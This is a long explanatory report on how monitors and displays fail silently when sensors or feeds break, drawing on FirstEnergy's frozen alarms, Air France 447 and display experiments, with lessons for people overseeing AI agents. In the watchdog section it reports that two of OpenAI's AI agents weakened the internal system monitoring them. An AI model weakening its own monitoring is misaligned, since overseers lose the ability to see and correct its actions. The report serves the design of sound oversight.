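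A heartbeat signal shows only that the part of the program sending it is running. If a separate routine in FirstEnergy's alarm program had sent the heartbeat, the signal could have continued while the alarms were frozen. An active connection doesn't guarantee that data is arriving either. *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025), a presentation by PJM, a grid operator in the eastern US, describes a control centre where maintenance on a backup power supply knocked out a firewall. An addressing fault then blocked the data, although the secure connection between the centres still showed as active.

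A test alarm avoids this problem. The system simulates an event at the start of the chain, such as a breaker opening in a substation, and checks that an alarm for it reaches the operator's screen. One test a minute would have exposed FirstEnergy's failure at about 14:15, and another after the restart would have shown the IT staff that the alarms were still not working. The test should share as much of a real alarm's path as possible. If the software handles test events separately from an early stage, the tests can succeed when real alarms fail.

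Neither method would reliably have caught Microsoft's fault, because the logs were only partly missing and a test record might well have got through. Numbering the records helps, because a receiver that gets records 1 to 412 and 431 to 1,000 can detect that 18 are missing. If each heartbeat also carries the number of the latest record, the receiver can detect when the most recent ones are lost. But numbering can't reveal an event that the source never recorded. Datadog Security Labs found gaps of this kind in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, where changes to certain agent settings did not produce the expected entries in the activity log, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. The only way to find such a gap is to make the change deliberately and look for the entry.

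### Timestamps and ages

An age is easier to read than a timestamp because the overseer doesn't have to subtract. The invoice agent's stale tile, for example, could read "checking invoice 214, received 20 minutes ago". The display can also grey out values older than some limit, which has to differ between values because 20 minutes is a long time for a running agent's current step but a short time for yesterday's bank balance.

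The time shown with a reading has to be when it was measured. If the display shows when it last redrew the screen or when a server last forwarded the value, a stale reading gets a new timestamp each time. OpenAI's stored addresses were usable but out of date, and a warning about their age could have alerted the engineers before the addresses expired.

A displayed data age can also mislead, because the program that calculates it may freeze along with everything else and leave the tile reading "5 seconds ago". A moving element, such as a ticking clock, helps people spot a frozen screen, but only if its movement depends on the arriving data. The paper in FirstEnergy's charts kept moving because a motor drove it, so its movement didn't show that the readings were live. The overseer can also compare the screen with a separate clock on the wall.

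A timestamp does not show whether a fresh value is correct. For alarms, "last alarm 14:14" could mean either that nothing has gone wrong since or that the alarm system has failed, so the panel should also show the time of the last successful test. Under US nuclear guidance, displays should indicate whether they are working, but operators can overlook the indication, as the officers of the Royal Majesty did.

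### Watchdogs outside the system

A watchdog is a program or device that monitors another program's heartbeat and, when the heartbeat stops, usually raises an alarm or restarts the program. If it runs on the same server as that program, it fails when the server does, so it should run on a different machine with its own power supply and network connection. It should also have its own way of reaching people, such as a text message or a siren.

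FirstEnergy's automatic pages were close to a watchdog, but they went only to IT staff. They reported failed terminals and servers but not the stalled alarm program, which had failed first. A watchdog for alarms should notify the people who rely on the alarms and tell them what to do, with a message such as "No alarms since 14:14. Check the line status pages by hand."

Automatic restarts can hide a recurring fault, and they don't help if the fault survives them. At FirstEnergy, the stalled alarm program carried over to the backup server and stayed frozen after the main server was restarted. A watchdog should therefore check after a restart that a test alarm gets through, and call a person if it doesn't.

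The watchdog can also fail silently. Two watchdogs can monitor each other, or one can send a regular message to an outside service that raises an alarm if the message stops. The outside service can fail too, but a silent failure now requires both to fail at once. An AI agent must also be unable to switch off its watchdog. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened parts of the internal system that monitored them.

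### A second alarm path

A second path carries alarms to the overseer independently of the main one. The auxiliary printer did this when the annunciator locked up, and the telephone did it at FirstEnergy, where AEP's information was especially valuable because it came from AEP's own equipment at the other end of the transmission line. To be independent, a second path needs its own power and network, and preferably its own sensors and software. The NRC cites a 2008 analysis by Geddes and colleagues that found non-safety systems in nuclear plants are more prone to common-cause failure partly because they share resources such as power supplies.

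Second paths also create new faults. In another incident PJM describes, a failed connection left two servers each acting as the main one, a fault engineers call "split brain". Their databases stopped matching, and the control system needed a complete restart. Split brain can happen wherever a backup takes over because it has lost contact with the main system, which may still be working.

Getting people to respond well when the two paths disagree is harder. FirstEnergy's operators had good information from the second path for over an hour but rejected it because their own screens showed no alarms. A written rule could help by requiring operators to treat an outside report that contradicts the display as a sign that the display may have failed, and to run a test alarm and open the relevant page before replying. AEP first called at 14:32, so a check then would probably have revealed the alarm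 failure 70 minutes earlier, before any of the three lines was lost for good. The rule would add a few minutes' work for every mistaken caller, which seems small for a control room that rarely gets such calls. An overseer who receives dozens of contradictory messages a day would need software to do the check.

### Emergency access

OpenAI concluded that its engineers need a way into the control plane "in any circumstances", which it calls a break-glass mechanism. This could be control plane capacity reserved for emergency commands, or a separate network connection with its own login details. OpenAI also plans to make the data plane less dependent on the control plane, so that services can run for longer without it.

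For the office worker with the invoice agent, the equivalent is a way to stop payments without using the agent's dashboard. For example, the bank could block the agent's account, which would work even if the dashboard, the agent and the company's network were all down.

Emergency access bypasses the usual controls, so attackers want it too. Organisations can limit it to a few people and send an alert each time someone uses it. They also have to practise using it, because people tend to discover only during an emergency that a rarely used login has expired. OpenAI promises to test its defences by deliberately rolling out bad changes and checking that its systems detect and reverse them. A control room could test its alarms in a similar way by freezing them during an exercise and timing how long the operators take to notice.

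Even when staff have full access to a failed system, repairing it may mean losing displays that still work. After an operator reported the dead alarms at 15:42, FirstEnergy's staff considered a "cold reboot", which shuts down and restarts every computer in the system. It would have fixed the fault, as it did early the next morning. But they decided against it because the operators would have lost most of their remaining displays during the reboot, while the grid was already failing. The operators would not have had to choose if the engineers had been able to reset the alarm program completely without affecting the rest of the system.

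## Lost airspeed in the cockpit: Air France 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, lost its airspeed readings over the Atlantic at night. Its pilots had less than a minute to make sense of their displays, whereas FirstEnergy's operators had well over an hour to find out that their alarms were dead. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the first fault, and all 228 people on board died.

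According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the speed sensors. The ice made each speed display wrong for about a minute at most, and the engines and flight controls worked until the end of the flight.

### How ice falsifies the speed

An airliner measures its speed through the air with pitot probes, small tubes that face forward. Air that runs into a tube comes to a stop, which raises its pressure. Other sensors measure the static pressure, that of the undisturbed air outside. The ratio of the two gives the Mach number M, the speed as a fraction of the speed of sound:

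total pressure / static pressure = (1 + 0.2 M²)^3.5

At Mach 0.8, roughly the A330's cruising speed, the pressure in the pitot tube is 52% above the static pressure. If ice blocks the tube so that the excess falls to 6%, the computers calculate Mach 0.3. In BEA's worked example, the displayed airspeed then drops from 272 knots to 97.

The false Mach number also corrupts the values the computers derive from it. They calculate the wind by comparing airspeed with ground speed, which comes from motion sensors inside the aircraft. In the same example, a 30-knot headwind appears as a 249-knot tailwind. Wind can't change that much within seconds, so a check for sudden changes would expose the fault.

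On the A330-200, the version that crashed, the computers correct the static pressure for the Mach number, so the altimeter reading falls by about 300 feet, an error small enough to be believable. Barthe's *Unreliable Speed*, a 2007 article for Airbus's safety magazine, lists altitude and vertical speed as reliable when only a pitot probe is blocked. That is nearly true of the longer A330-300, but not of the A330-200.

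### Why all three probes failed

The A330 has three pitot probes, each with its own heating control and its own computer to calculate the speed. The investigators found no fault in the heating controls. Ice crystals bounce off the outside of a probe, but some enter the opening. They clog the tube if they arrive faster than the heater can melt them and the drain holes can clear the water. The blockage usually clears by itself after a minute or two. Because the three probes had the same design and flew through the same cloud, they were exposed to a common-cause failure that the separate heaters and computers did little to prevent.

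Air France had begun replacing this probe model, modifying its first aircraft on 30 May, two days before the accident. EASA, the European aviation regulator, later banned the model from the A330 and allowed at most one probe of its successor on each aircraft. Air France switched to another maker's probes, at first in two of the three positions and by February 2010 in all three. The new probes may well freeze less often, but they still share the same weaknesses because all three are the same make.

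Comparing the probes with each other has limits too. The flight control computers use the middle of the three speeds, which is correct if one probe freezes and the readings are 275, 275 and 60 knots. If two freeze and the readings are 275, 60 and 60, the computers reject the only correct one. They therefore also check whether the chosen speed falls by more than 30 knots within a second. Barthe had warned pilots that two or even all three sources can give identical wrong values, and advised them not to reject a suspect source by instinct.

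### What the pilots' displays did

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected with a loud alarm. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit, one to fly and one to monitor. The flying pilot took the controls and pulled the nose up sharply. BEA attributes this mainly to startle, although a false drop in the displayed altitude may have contributed. The left speed display had fallen from about 275 knots to 60. Eleven seconds after the alarm, the monitoring pilot said, "we've lost the speeds".

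The left display showed the wrong airspeed for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54 and the right display for up to 61. The right display might have recovered sooner if the monitoring pilot had not switched it to a different source just before its own became valid again.

The flight controls had also changed mode. Normally, the A330's computers limit how far a pilot can raise the nose, so that the aircraft can't stall. Without reliable airspeed data, they switch to a fallback mode called alternate law, which has no such limit. The monitoring pilot read "alternate law" aloud. But the main display marked the change only with small symbols, much as the Royal Majesty's receiver had, and the markers for the lowest safe speed disappeared from the speed scale. BEA thinks the flying pilot may still have believed that the aircraft couldn't stall.

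The fault messages did not help the crew identify the problem. Pilots learn to look for a diagnosis on a central screen, which has room for seven lines of messages. That night the screen showed the loss of the autopilot, the automatic thrust control and the protections. Several computers had detected the false speeds, but each reported only the effects on its own functions. One message gave a maximum speed and none gave a minimum, which could suggest that flying too fast was the main danger. The crew had practised losing airspeed in the simulator, but without any such messages. BEA recommended that EASA consider a dedicated warning showing the cause.

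The most misleading display was probably the flight director, a pair of green bars in the middle of the main screen that show a pilot how to steer. The bars disappear when fewer than two speed sources are valid and return automatically about a second after two sources agree. On this flight they disappeared and returned several times. Before the fault, they had guided the aircraft to hold its altitude, but from 2:10:26 they returned with a target climb of 6,000 feet per minute, roughly the rate at which the aircraft was already climbing. By the time the main stall warning started, the target climb was 1,400 feet per minute. A small text line showed the new mode, but neither pilot mentioned it.

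BEA studied thirteen other flights on which an A330 or A340 lost airspeed in cruise. The flight director bars disappeared and then returned on all of them, and no crew appears to have switched them off, although the procedure requires it. BEA suggests that pilots who have seen the bars disappear when the data is bad will assume the data is good when the bars return.

### The stall warning that stopped

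A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, becomes too large. The A330 measures this angle with sensors that are not affected by ice in the pitot probes. But its stall warning also depended on airspeed in two ways.

The stall warning sounds when the wing's angle of attack exceeds a threshold, which is lower at high Mach numbers because the wing stalls at a smaller angle. When the airspeed probes froze and the Mach number appeared to drop, the threshold jumped to about 10 degrees. This probably cut short the warning that had started at 2:10:10, so the pilots heard only fragments of it. The warning sounded again at 2:10:51 and continued for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. An altitude alert had been sounding for most of the time since the autopilot disconnected, and no visual signal specific to a stall accompanied the voice warning.

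The other link is a validity rule. If all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle readings as invalid and the warning stops. The rule is meant to prevent false warnings, since the sensors need airflow to measure an angle.

Shortly after the captain returned to the cockpit at 2:11:42, the nose was up and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, so the air was reaching it from more than 40 degrees below. Forward-facing pitot tubes register little of such a flow. All the measured speeds became invalid, this time because of the stall itself, and the stall warning stopped.

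To recover, the pilots had to lower the nose. But when they did, the measured speed rose, the angle readings became valid and the warning started again. When they raised the nose, the warning stopped. It came back ten times after 2:11:45, and at least twice the flying pilot responded by pulling up.

The rule probably did not cause the crash. The pilots had already ignored a correct warning for 54 seconds, and BEA thinks it was doubtless too late to save the aircraft when the captain arrived. The rule did make his task much harder, because he hadn't seen the climb and had to work out what was happening from a warning that kept starting and stopping.

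### Removing invalid data or labelling it

The 60-knot rule hides a suspect value instead of flagging it, and both choices have good arguments behind them.

A good argument for removing unreliable data from the display is that people act on what they see, especially when they are frightened and short of time. A pilot who believes a false reading of 60 knots may dive, and the officers of the Royal Majesty overlooked a label for 33 hours. Agreement between sources is also a poor safeguard. In two of BEA's thirteen cases, crews re-engaged the autopilot while two speeds agreed and were both wrong. In 2010 EASA told crews to wait until the speeds had been consistent with flight for 30 seconds before reconnecting it, a far stricter test than the one second after which the flight director bars return. The stall warning sounded on nine of the thirteen flights, generally because of turbulence, and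 many crews in such incidents thought it made no sense. Letting it sound on unreliable data would give pilots more reason to ignore it.

Removing a suspect reading has a drawback, though, because people draw conclusions from its absence. Pilots naturally take the end of a warning to mean that the danger has passed, but on this aircraft it could also mean that the danger had grown beyond what the designers expected. The rule for deciding which readings are valid can be wrong too. Here, it assumed that an aircraft with such a low measured speed was not in flight. Even a very inaccurate angle-of-attack reading would have been enough to justify the warning, because a reading of 40 degrees could have been 25 degrees too high and the true angle would still have been past the threshold.

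The BEA recommended that EASA review whether the flight director bars should return without action by the crew and, separately, whether the stall warning should keep working at very low measured speeds. Separate reviews seem right because a false instruction from the bars is worse than none, while a missing warning of danger can be worse than a false one.

A warning could also have a third state besides on and off, such as "Stall warning unavailable. Last valid angle 40°, 3 seconds ago." A sensor that detects weight on the wheels could suppress false warnings on the ground without using airspeed.

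A monitor that reads AI agents' traces could mislead people in the same way. Suppose it skips any trace it cannot parse, and an agent stuck in a loop produces garbled logs. The monitor would stop flagging problems when the agent is at its worst. If an office worker then restarts the agent and the logs become readable, the flags return, and the restart looks like the cause of the trouble. Counting unreadable traces separately from clean ones would avoid this. The cockpit evidence doesn't show how often people overseeing software would misinterpret the absence of flags.

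### Flying by pitch and thrust

A pilot can control an aircraft's speed without measuring it, because in steady flight a given weight, altitude, nose angle (pitch) and engine thrust produce a predictable speed. In the Airbus procedure Barthe describes, if safety is at risk, the crew first sets a memorised pitch and thrust. The memorised pitch for cruise is 5 degrees. The crew then levels off, looks up more exact values in a handbook and tries to identify the faulty source.

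BEA's simulation suggests that very little intervention would have been enough at first. It ran the accident flight up to 2:10:54 without the flying pilot's inputs. The aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed only slightly. Fan speed was 84% and level flight needed 95%, so the crew would have had to add thrust before long.

None of the thirteen other crews appears to have used the procedure, but their aircraft stayed within safe limits. Most kept a cruising attitude or deliberately descended. Apart from those descents, altitude varied by only about a thousand feet. After the accident, EASA's test pilots tried multiple probe blockages in an Airbus simulator and confirmed the failure's existing rating of "major", which means that crews should be able to manage it.

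Neither result is very reassuring. If one such event in twenty ended in disaster, thirteen in a row would still end safely about half the time (0.95^13 = 0.51). Test pilots in a simulator know that a failure is coming, and startle played a large part in the flight 447 accident. BEA concluded that the accident did not support the assumptions about crew behaviour behind the "major" rating.

### Backup speeds from other sensors

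By 2007 Airbus also offered the Back-Up Speed Scale, a display that was optional on the A330. It used the angle of attack, which indicates how close the wing is to a stall regardless of what the pitot probes measure. Jean-Michel Roy, Airbus's training chief, told FlightGlobal that the company had seen cases in which the computers could not isolate the faulty source. When the crew switches off all three air data sources, coloured bands replace the speed numbers, and the pilot keeps the pointer in the green band. The altitude then comes from GPS.

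The bands are less precise, but they show what the pilot most needs to know, whether the aircraft is too slow, too fast or safe. However, they are for use only below 25,000 feet, and flight 447 was at 35,000. Ice can also affect the angle sensors. The US Department of Transportation's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* required new emergency guidance for A320-family crews because the scale could be wrong if two angle sensors iced up together.

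A newer version calculates a number. In steady flight the lift equals the aircraft's weight W, and in turbulence or a turn it equals W times the load factor n, which motion sensors measure. Lift also depends on the speed V, the air density ρ, the wing area S and a coefficient C that rises with the angle of attack α. Solving for the speed gives:

V = √(2nW / (ρ S C(α)))

Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* gives the accuracy of this "digital backup speed" as ±15 knots. The display strikes through the last digit to show pilots how coarse the number is. Pilots can switch back to the normal reading when the probes recover.

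The accuracy of the estimate depends on the phase of flight. According to BEA, one degree of angle corresponds to about 25 knots in cruise but only 5 knots during take-off and approach. A 15-knot error therefore corresponds to 0.6 degrees in cruise and 3 degrees near the ground, which is probably one reason the older scale was limited to lower altitudes. In cruise, the stall warning speed is about 40 knots below the normal speed, so a reading 15 knots too high still leaves a margin of 25 knots. The maximum permitted speed is only about 10 knots above normal, but BEA considers a modest overspeed much less dangerous than a stall in a modern airliner.

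| Substitute | What the pilot gets | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised pitch and thrust | Safe settings at once | Pilots must recognise the failure and recall them under stress |
| Handbook tables | Settings for the weight and altitude | Takes time to look up |
| Back-Up Speed Scale | Coloured bands | Below 25,000 feet; ice can affect the angle sensors |
| Digital backup speed | A number, ±15 knots | Needs the correct weight and a good angle reading |

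The newer system also lets the autopilot stay on when all three normal speeds are lost. If the backup speed fails too, the autopilot can still hold altitude and heading. Keeping the autopilot on might have spared the crew of flight 447 the sudden handover that startled them. Airbus has also added a red "STALL" message to the main display. Airbus' *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* (2025) describes deriving airspeed from the engines, which are less sensitive to debris than a pitot tube.

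Many aircraft still lack these features. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) reports that 31% of the A320 family and 11% of A330s have the digital backup speed. It activates more than once a day across the fleet. Software that limits how far pilots can raise the nose in alternate law is installed on 20% of the A320 family and no A330s.

An organisation could prepare similar substitutes for AI agents. If the invoice agent's feed fails, the office worker could let it continue under a preset limit, such as making only repeat payments to known suppliers, up to last month's amounts. Like memorised pitch and thrust settings, the limit has to be ready before the failure, and it is safe only if the software enforcing it doesn't depend on the lost feed.

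### An alert that most 737 MAX crews did not have

On flight 447 the computers detected the conflicting speeds and acted on them but did not show the pilots the cause. On most Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, an alert for conflicting sensors did not work. Boeing intended a message to appear whenever the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. But Aviation Today's *Boeing Knew the AOA Disagree Alert on the 737 MAX Didn’t Work* (2019) reported that the software linked the message to an optional indicator, which only about a fifth of customers had bought. Neither the Lion Air aircraft that crashed in 2018 nor the Ethiopian Airlines one that crashed in 2019 had a working alert. In both accidents, investigators suspected that false data from an angle-of-attack sensor had triggered software that pushed the nose down.

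Boeing discovered the error in 2017 and told the US regulator 13 months later, in November 2018, according to Insurance Journal (2019). In a statement reproduced in Runway Girl Network's *Press Statement*, Boeing called the alert supplemental information that was not necessary for safe operation.

The alert would have directed crews and mechanics to the sensors, and Boeing's own design requirements had made it standard. Boeing is right that two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which of them is wrong, and the alert would not have told the pilots how to stop the software. But pilots without the alert could easily have taken its absence to mean that the sensors agreed. Feeding two different angles into the display system of an aircraft without the optional indicator would have revealed the error before delivery.

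## Experiments on displays with failed or missing sensors

Accident investigators can explain how a display misled a crew, but they can't rerun the accident with a different display. Experimenters can come close by simulating a process, making a sensor fail and comparing people using different displays. Most of the experiments below concern a type of graphic display that researchers developed for power plants and other industrial processes. It helps operators understand a plant but depends heavily on the plant's sensors.

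### Displays that draw relations

A traditional control room has roughly one gauge per sensor, and operators have to work out in their heads how the readings fit together. Vicente and Rasmussen proposed ecological interface design, in which the designer works out which physical laws and limits connect the variables, then draws those connections as shapes. In a water tank, for example, the level rises when more water flows in than out. A display can show the two flows as bars and join their tips with a line. A flat line means the level is steady, and a sloping line shows which way it is moving and how fast.

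*Development of Advanced Direct Perception Displays for Nuclear Power Plants*, by Jones, Shaheen and colleagues at the University of Illinois, describes a triangular display whose corners depend on three reactor variables: the power density of the fuel, the pressure of the coolant and the safety margin before boiling starts to insulate the fuel. At full power the triangle should cover a white outline, so a fault appears as a lopsided shape. The triangle is green inside the outline and turns amber or red as it crosses outer limits. Under this colour rule, a pressure sensor that failed to zero would distort the triangle but leave it green, because zero does not exceed any limit. During start-up, when a lopsided triangle is normal, the failure could be hard to notice.

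*Ecological Interface Design* (Bijsterbosch, 2015), a thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes two opposing predictions about sensor failures. One is that operators who can see the relations between readings should notice when a faulty reading breaks one of them. The other is that a clear display is easy to believe, so operators may mistake what it shows for the actual state of the plant. Some control engineers would leave sensor failures to software that uses analytical redundancy. Supporters of ecological design reply that such software handles only the failures its designers anticipated, and that unexpected ones require human judgment.

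### One failed sensor out of 35

Moray and colleagues tested a graphic display for the NRC in the early 1990s. It combined readings from 35 sensors into one curve based on the Rankine cycle, in which a power plant boils water, drives a turbine with the steam and condenses the steam back into water. The researchers compared the curve with ordinary gauges, and with the same gauges plus a graph of pressure against temperature. Undergraduates, graduate students and professional reactor operators watched nine recorded scenarios on a desktop computer. All three groups detected and diagnosed faults better with the curve. According to Jones and colleagues, the professionals diagnosed disturbances almost 30% better with the curve than with the gauges, although the display was new to them.

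Two of the scenarios involved faulty instruments. In one, a steam generator's pressure sensor failed and read zero, and in the other, a level reading drifted from normal to zero. In a 1994 paper, which the NRC quotes, Moray and colleagues observed that a single failed sensor made the shape of the curve "physically meaningless" and very hard to interpret. An operator using the gauges would still have had 34 usable readings. Moray and colleagues warned that the benefits of displays like the curve in normal operation might not make up for a collapse under other conditions.

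This warning rests on the researchers' observations, since they did not analyse the sensor failures separately from the other scenarios. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much worse people did with the broken curve than with the gauges. When the curve is badly out of shape, operators can at least see that something is wrong. A slow sensor drift may be more dangerous because it deforms the curve gradually, as a real disturbance might.

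Software could reduce the effect of bad readings by checking each one before drawing the curve. A pressure of zero is impossible in a running steam generator, so the software could leave that point out and bridge the gap with a dotted line. This check would not catch a reading that is wrong but possible.

### A drifting sensor in a tank

The tank shows how a wrong but possible reading can spread through a display. The NRC explains the problem with an example adapted from Reising and Sanderson, and the numbers here are made up to illustrate it. Suppose that a tank has a floor area of 10 m² and holds 3 m of water. A pump removes 2.0 m³ a minute and the same amount flows in. Sensors measure the level and the outflow, while software calculates the inflow:

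inflow = outflow + floor area × rate of change of the level

The level sensor now starts to drift upward by 1 cm a minute while the actual water level stays constant. The software adds 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 to the outflow, so the display shows an inflow of 2.1 m³ a minute. It also shows the level rising, and the line between the two bars slopes to match the difference between inflow and outflow. All the readings agree with each other, so the operator has no reason to suspect the sensor.

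If the operator closes the inlet valve slightly, until the display shows a balance, the real inflow drops to 1.9 m³ a minute and the real level falls by 1 cm a minute. This cancels the sensor's drift, so the display shows a steady level and equal flows. Five hours later the tank is empty, and the display still shows about 3 m of water.

A flow meter on the inlet would expose the fault, because it would keep reading 2.0 while the level appeared to rise:

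| What is really happening | Level reading | Outflow meter | Calculated inflow | Inflow meter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tank is in balance | Steady | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| The inflow has risen to 2.1 | Up 1 cm a minute | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| The level sensor is drifting | Up 1 cm a minute | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Extra water is leaking in past the meter | Up 1 cm a minute | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Without the inflow meter, the last three rows are identical. With it, the operator can tell a real rise in inflow from a drifting sensor, but not a drifting sensor from a leak into the tank. To tell those two apart, the operator needs a second level sensor or a look inside the tank.

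The flow meters also have to be accurate enough to reveal drift in the level reading. If each meter can be off by 0.02 m³ a minute, the two can disagree by 0.04 when nothing is wrong. If the level reading drifts by 1 cm a minute, the mismatch is 0.1, which is large enough to notice. A drift of 1 mm a minute creates a mismatch of only 0.01, which is lost in the meter error, although the level reading will be off by 6 cm after an hour.

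The invoice agent's dashboard could have the same fault. Suppose it counts the invoices waiting and paid, and uses those counts to calculate how many have arrived. Each hour 20 invoices arrive and the agent pays 20, but the counter fails to remove five of the paid ones from the queue. The dashboard then shows a growing queue and 25 arrivals an hour, which looks like a busy day. If the office worker starts a second agent to clear the queue, it may pay those five invoices again each hour. A separate count of arrivals from the mail server would show 20 and expose the error.

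### Diagnosis with full and minimal sensors

Reising and Sanderson (2004) tested how much the extra sensors help people. College students ran a simulated pasteurisation plant using either an ecological display or a conventional diagram of the pipes and instruments. For each display, one group had a full set of sensors and another had a minimal set, with software calculating the missing values. Each of the four groups had 11 students. In some trials part of the process failed, and in others a sensor failed. The students had to work out what was wrong.

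The students with the ecological display and full sensors diagnosed the most faults correctly, and were the only group to get more than half right. Those with the same display and minimal sensors did worst, and the two groups with the conventional diagram fell in between. Taking away sensors removed the ecological display's advantage, but it is less certain that it made this display worse than the diagram, because the difference between the two displays with minimal sensors was not statistically significant.

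The tank helps explain the result. A sloping line is useful evidence if its two ends come from different sensors, because a sensor fault can then break the expected relation. If software calculates one end from the same sensor that drives the level, the relation always holds, even when that sensor is faulty. The display then looks convincing, but the operator can't use the line to check it. A conventional diagram shows fewer calculated relations that could mislead the operator, so missing sensors matter less.

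In an earlier dissertation, *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, Reising (1999) found that sensor failures did not seem to harm students' steady control with either display. When software derived values from distant sensors, the ecological display still helped students detect a fault and reason about it, but their final diagnosis was less accurate. Averaged over all conditions, neither display was better.

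An operator who notices a fault but blames the wrong part may do harm, as in the tank, where adjusting a healthy valve slowly emptied it. The number of faults people detect is therefore an incomplete measure of a display. The NRC also cites work on pilots by Brou and colleagues (2007) to make the point that detecting a failure does not guarantee that people can manage it.

For an AI dashboard, the results suggest checking whether each value has its own source before drawing a graphic that compares them. A separate source probably helps more than a better drawing. Where none is available, the dashboard can at least mark the value as calculated, as US nuclear guidance recommends for control rooms.

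### Noisy sensors

Noise in a sensor can also affect the values calculated from it, and the calculation may amplify it. Suppose that the level sensor in the tank is accurate to 1 mm. Two readings a second apart may differ by 2 mm even if the water is still. Over the tank's 10 m² area, that is equivalent to a flow of 1.2 m³ a minute, so the calculated inflow can jump by more than half of its true value of 2.0 m³ a minute. Comparing readings a minute apart cuts the error to 0.02 m³ a minute, but the display then takes longer to show a real change.

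St-Cyr and Vicente studied how people cope with noise in a simulation called DURESS II. Two streams of water feed two reservoirs, and participants operate valves, pumps and heaters to keep each reservoir at a set temperature and meet the demand for water. The controls respond with a delay, and heating a nearly empty reservoir can damage it. One group saw a picture of the equipment with its readings, and the other saw the same picture with added graphics showing relations such as the balance of flows. Each of the three studies had 20 student participants.

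| Study | How the noise varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | At random between trials, based on the accuracy of commercial sensors | Both groups became slower and less steady as noise grew |
| 2005 | 60 trials at the industrial average, then blocks of ten at 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10 times that level | Both groups became slower, and the graphics group slowed more |
| 2006 | Only on selected sensors, in ten steps above the industrial average | The graphics group became slower and less steady, and the other group did not change |

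In the 2004 and 2006 studies, the participants with graphics changed how they controlled the plant as the noise increased. They steered by the shapes when noise was low, but at high noise the shapes were too distorted to be useful. In the 2005 study, the group without graphics controlled the plant less steadily at first but, oddly, recovered at the two highest noise levels. The researchers suspected a change of strategy, but they had not collected the data to check. Noise also rose from block to block in that study, so the participants had the most practice when conditions were worst, which may have hidden part of the harm from noise.

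From these studies, the NRC concludes that degraded sensors affect people using graphic displays more than people using traditional ones. St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, seem to contradict this. They gradually increased the noise on selected sensors in a newer version of the simulation. Participants with the ecological display reached their goals significantly faster at every noise level and kept steadier control, with fewer and shorter swings around the target.

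Both findings can be true because a display can be more sensitive to noise and still be the better choice. The NRC's conclusion is about how much performance drops as noise increases, while the 2013 result compares the two displays at the same noise level. Suppose, for illustration, that people take 5 minutes with graphics and 9 without. If heavy noise raises the time with graphics to 7 minutes and doesn't change the time without them, people with graphics are still 2 minutes faster. The two displays would be equal only if noise added 4 minutes to the time with graphics.

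Although the NRC published its review in 2025, a first version appeared in 2010, and the review cites the studies of 2004 to 2006 but not the 2013 paper. It recommends reducing the effects of bad sensors rather than avoiding graphic displays, and cites other research showing that these displays help operators, especially in unexpected events.

The noise studies don't show that graphic displays are safe when a sensor drifts. Noise makes a reading jump around the true value, so people can see it and average it out, but a drifting sensor's reading moves steadily away from that value. The noise studies measured how quickly and steadily people controlled a process, while Reising and Sanderson measured whether people could diagnose a fault. In their study, the ecological display lost its advantage when sensors were missing.

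A designer could show the uncertainty by drawing the line between the two flows as a band. In the tank, readings taken a second apart would produce a band so wide that the operator could see the slope was meaningless, while readings a minute apart would produce a narrow one. The NRC's account of the experiments does not include a test of such a band. The band would also show only the noise the designer knows about, and a drifting sensor would move a narrow band to the wrong place.

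### Faulty positions in air traffic control

An experiment at Delft University of Technology, described in Bijsterbosch's thesis, tested a graphic display together with advice from a computer, which is closer to the situation of someone who supervises an AI system. The 16 participants were students and staff who knew the display from earlier work, but none was a professional air traffic controller.

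Controllers have to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally. The display helps with this by drawing a circular diagram around a selected aircraft that covers its possible headings and speeds. Triangles in the diagram mark the choices that would lead to a conflict. To construct a triangle, the software draws a cone from the selected aircraft that just encloses a circle with a radius of 5 miles around the other one. If the distance between them is d miles, half the angle of the cone is:

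arcsin(5/d)

The angle is 30 degrees at 10 miles and about 7 degrees at 40 miles, so closer traffic produces wider triangles. The software then shifts the cone by the other aircraft's velocity to account for its motion.

The radar screen showed positions measured from the ground, but the triangles used positions that the aircraft broadcast. In the faulty runs, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 miles behind its true one. The circle around the false position had a radius of only 5 miles, so it didn't contain the aircraft. The triangle shifted, and part of the space that looked free would have led to a conflict.

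The controller could catch this error by comparing the two sources, because the triangle no longer pointed to the aircraft on the radar screen. Seen from the side at a distance of d miles, the error shifts the direction by arctan(7.5/d), which is 37 degrees at 10 miles but less than 9 at 50. The researchers judged that nobody would notice the shift by eye beyond 50 miles. In busy airspace, a controller would also have to find the right triangle among many overlapping ones.

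Half of the participants had an extra feature that linked the triangles to the radar screen. Clicking on a triangle lit up the matching aircraft, and pointing at an aircraft lit up its triangle. The computer gave advice on how to steer particular aircraft. Participants had 30 seconds to accept or reject it, after which the computer would act on it anyway. In the faulty runs, the false position made three of the four pieces of advice wrong.

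In the more complex traffic, significantly more of the people with the linking feature identified the faulty aircraft and explained the error. The designers had expected the links to save time, but people used them to inspect more diagrams, and in some conditions they took longer to respond.

The finding is encouraging but weak. Each group had only eight people, and the p-value was 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also ran many comparisons. If a feature had no effect, ten independent tests of it would still have a 40% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 (1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40). Bijsterbosch cites one similar result from Ham and colleagues, who compared three displays of a reactor's cooling system and found that people did best with the one that showed the links explicitly.

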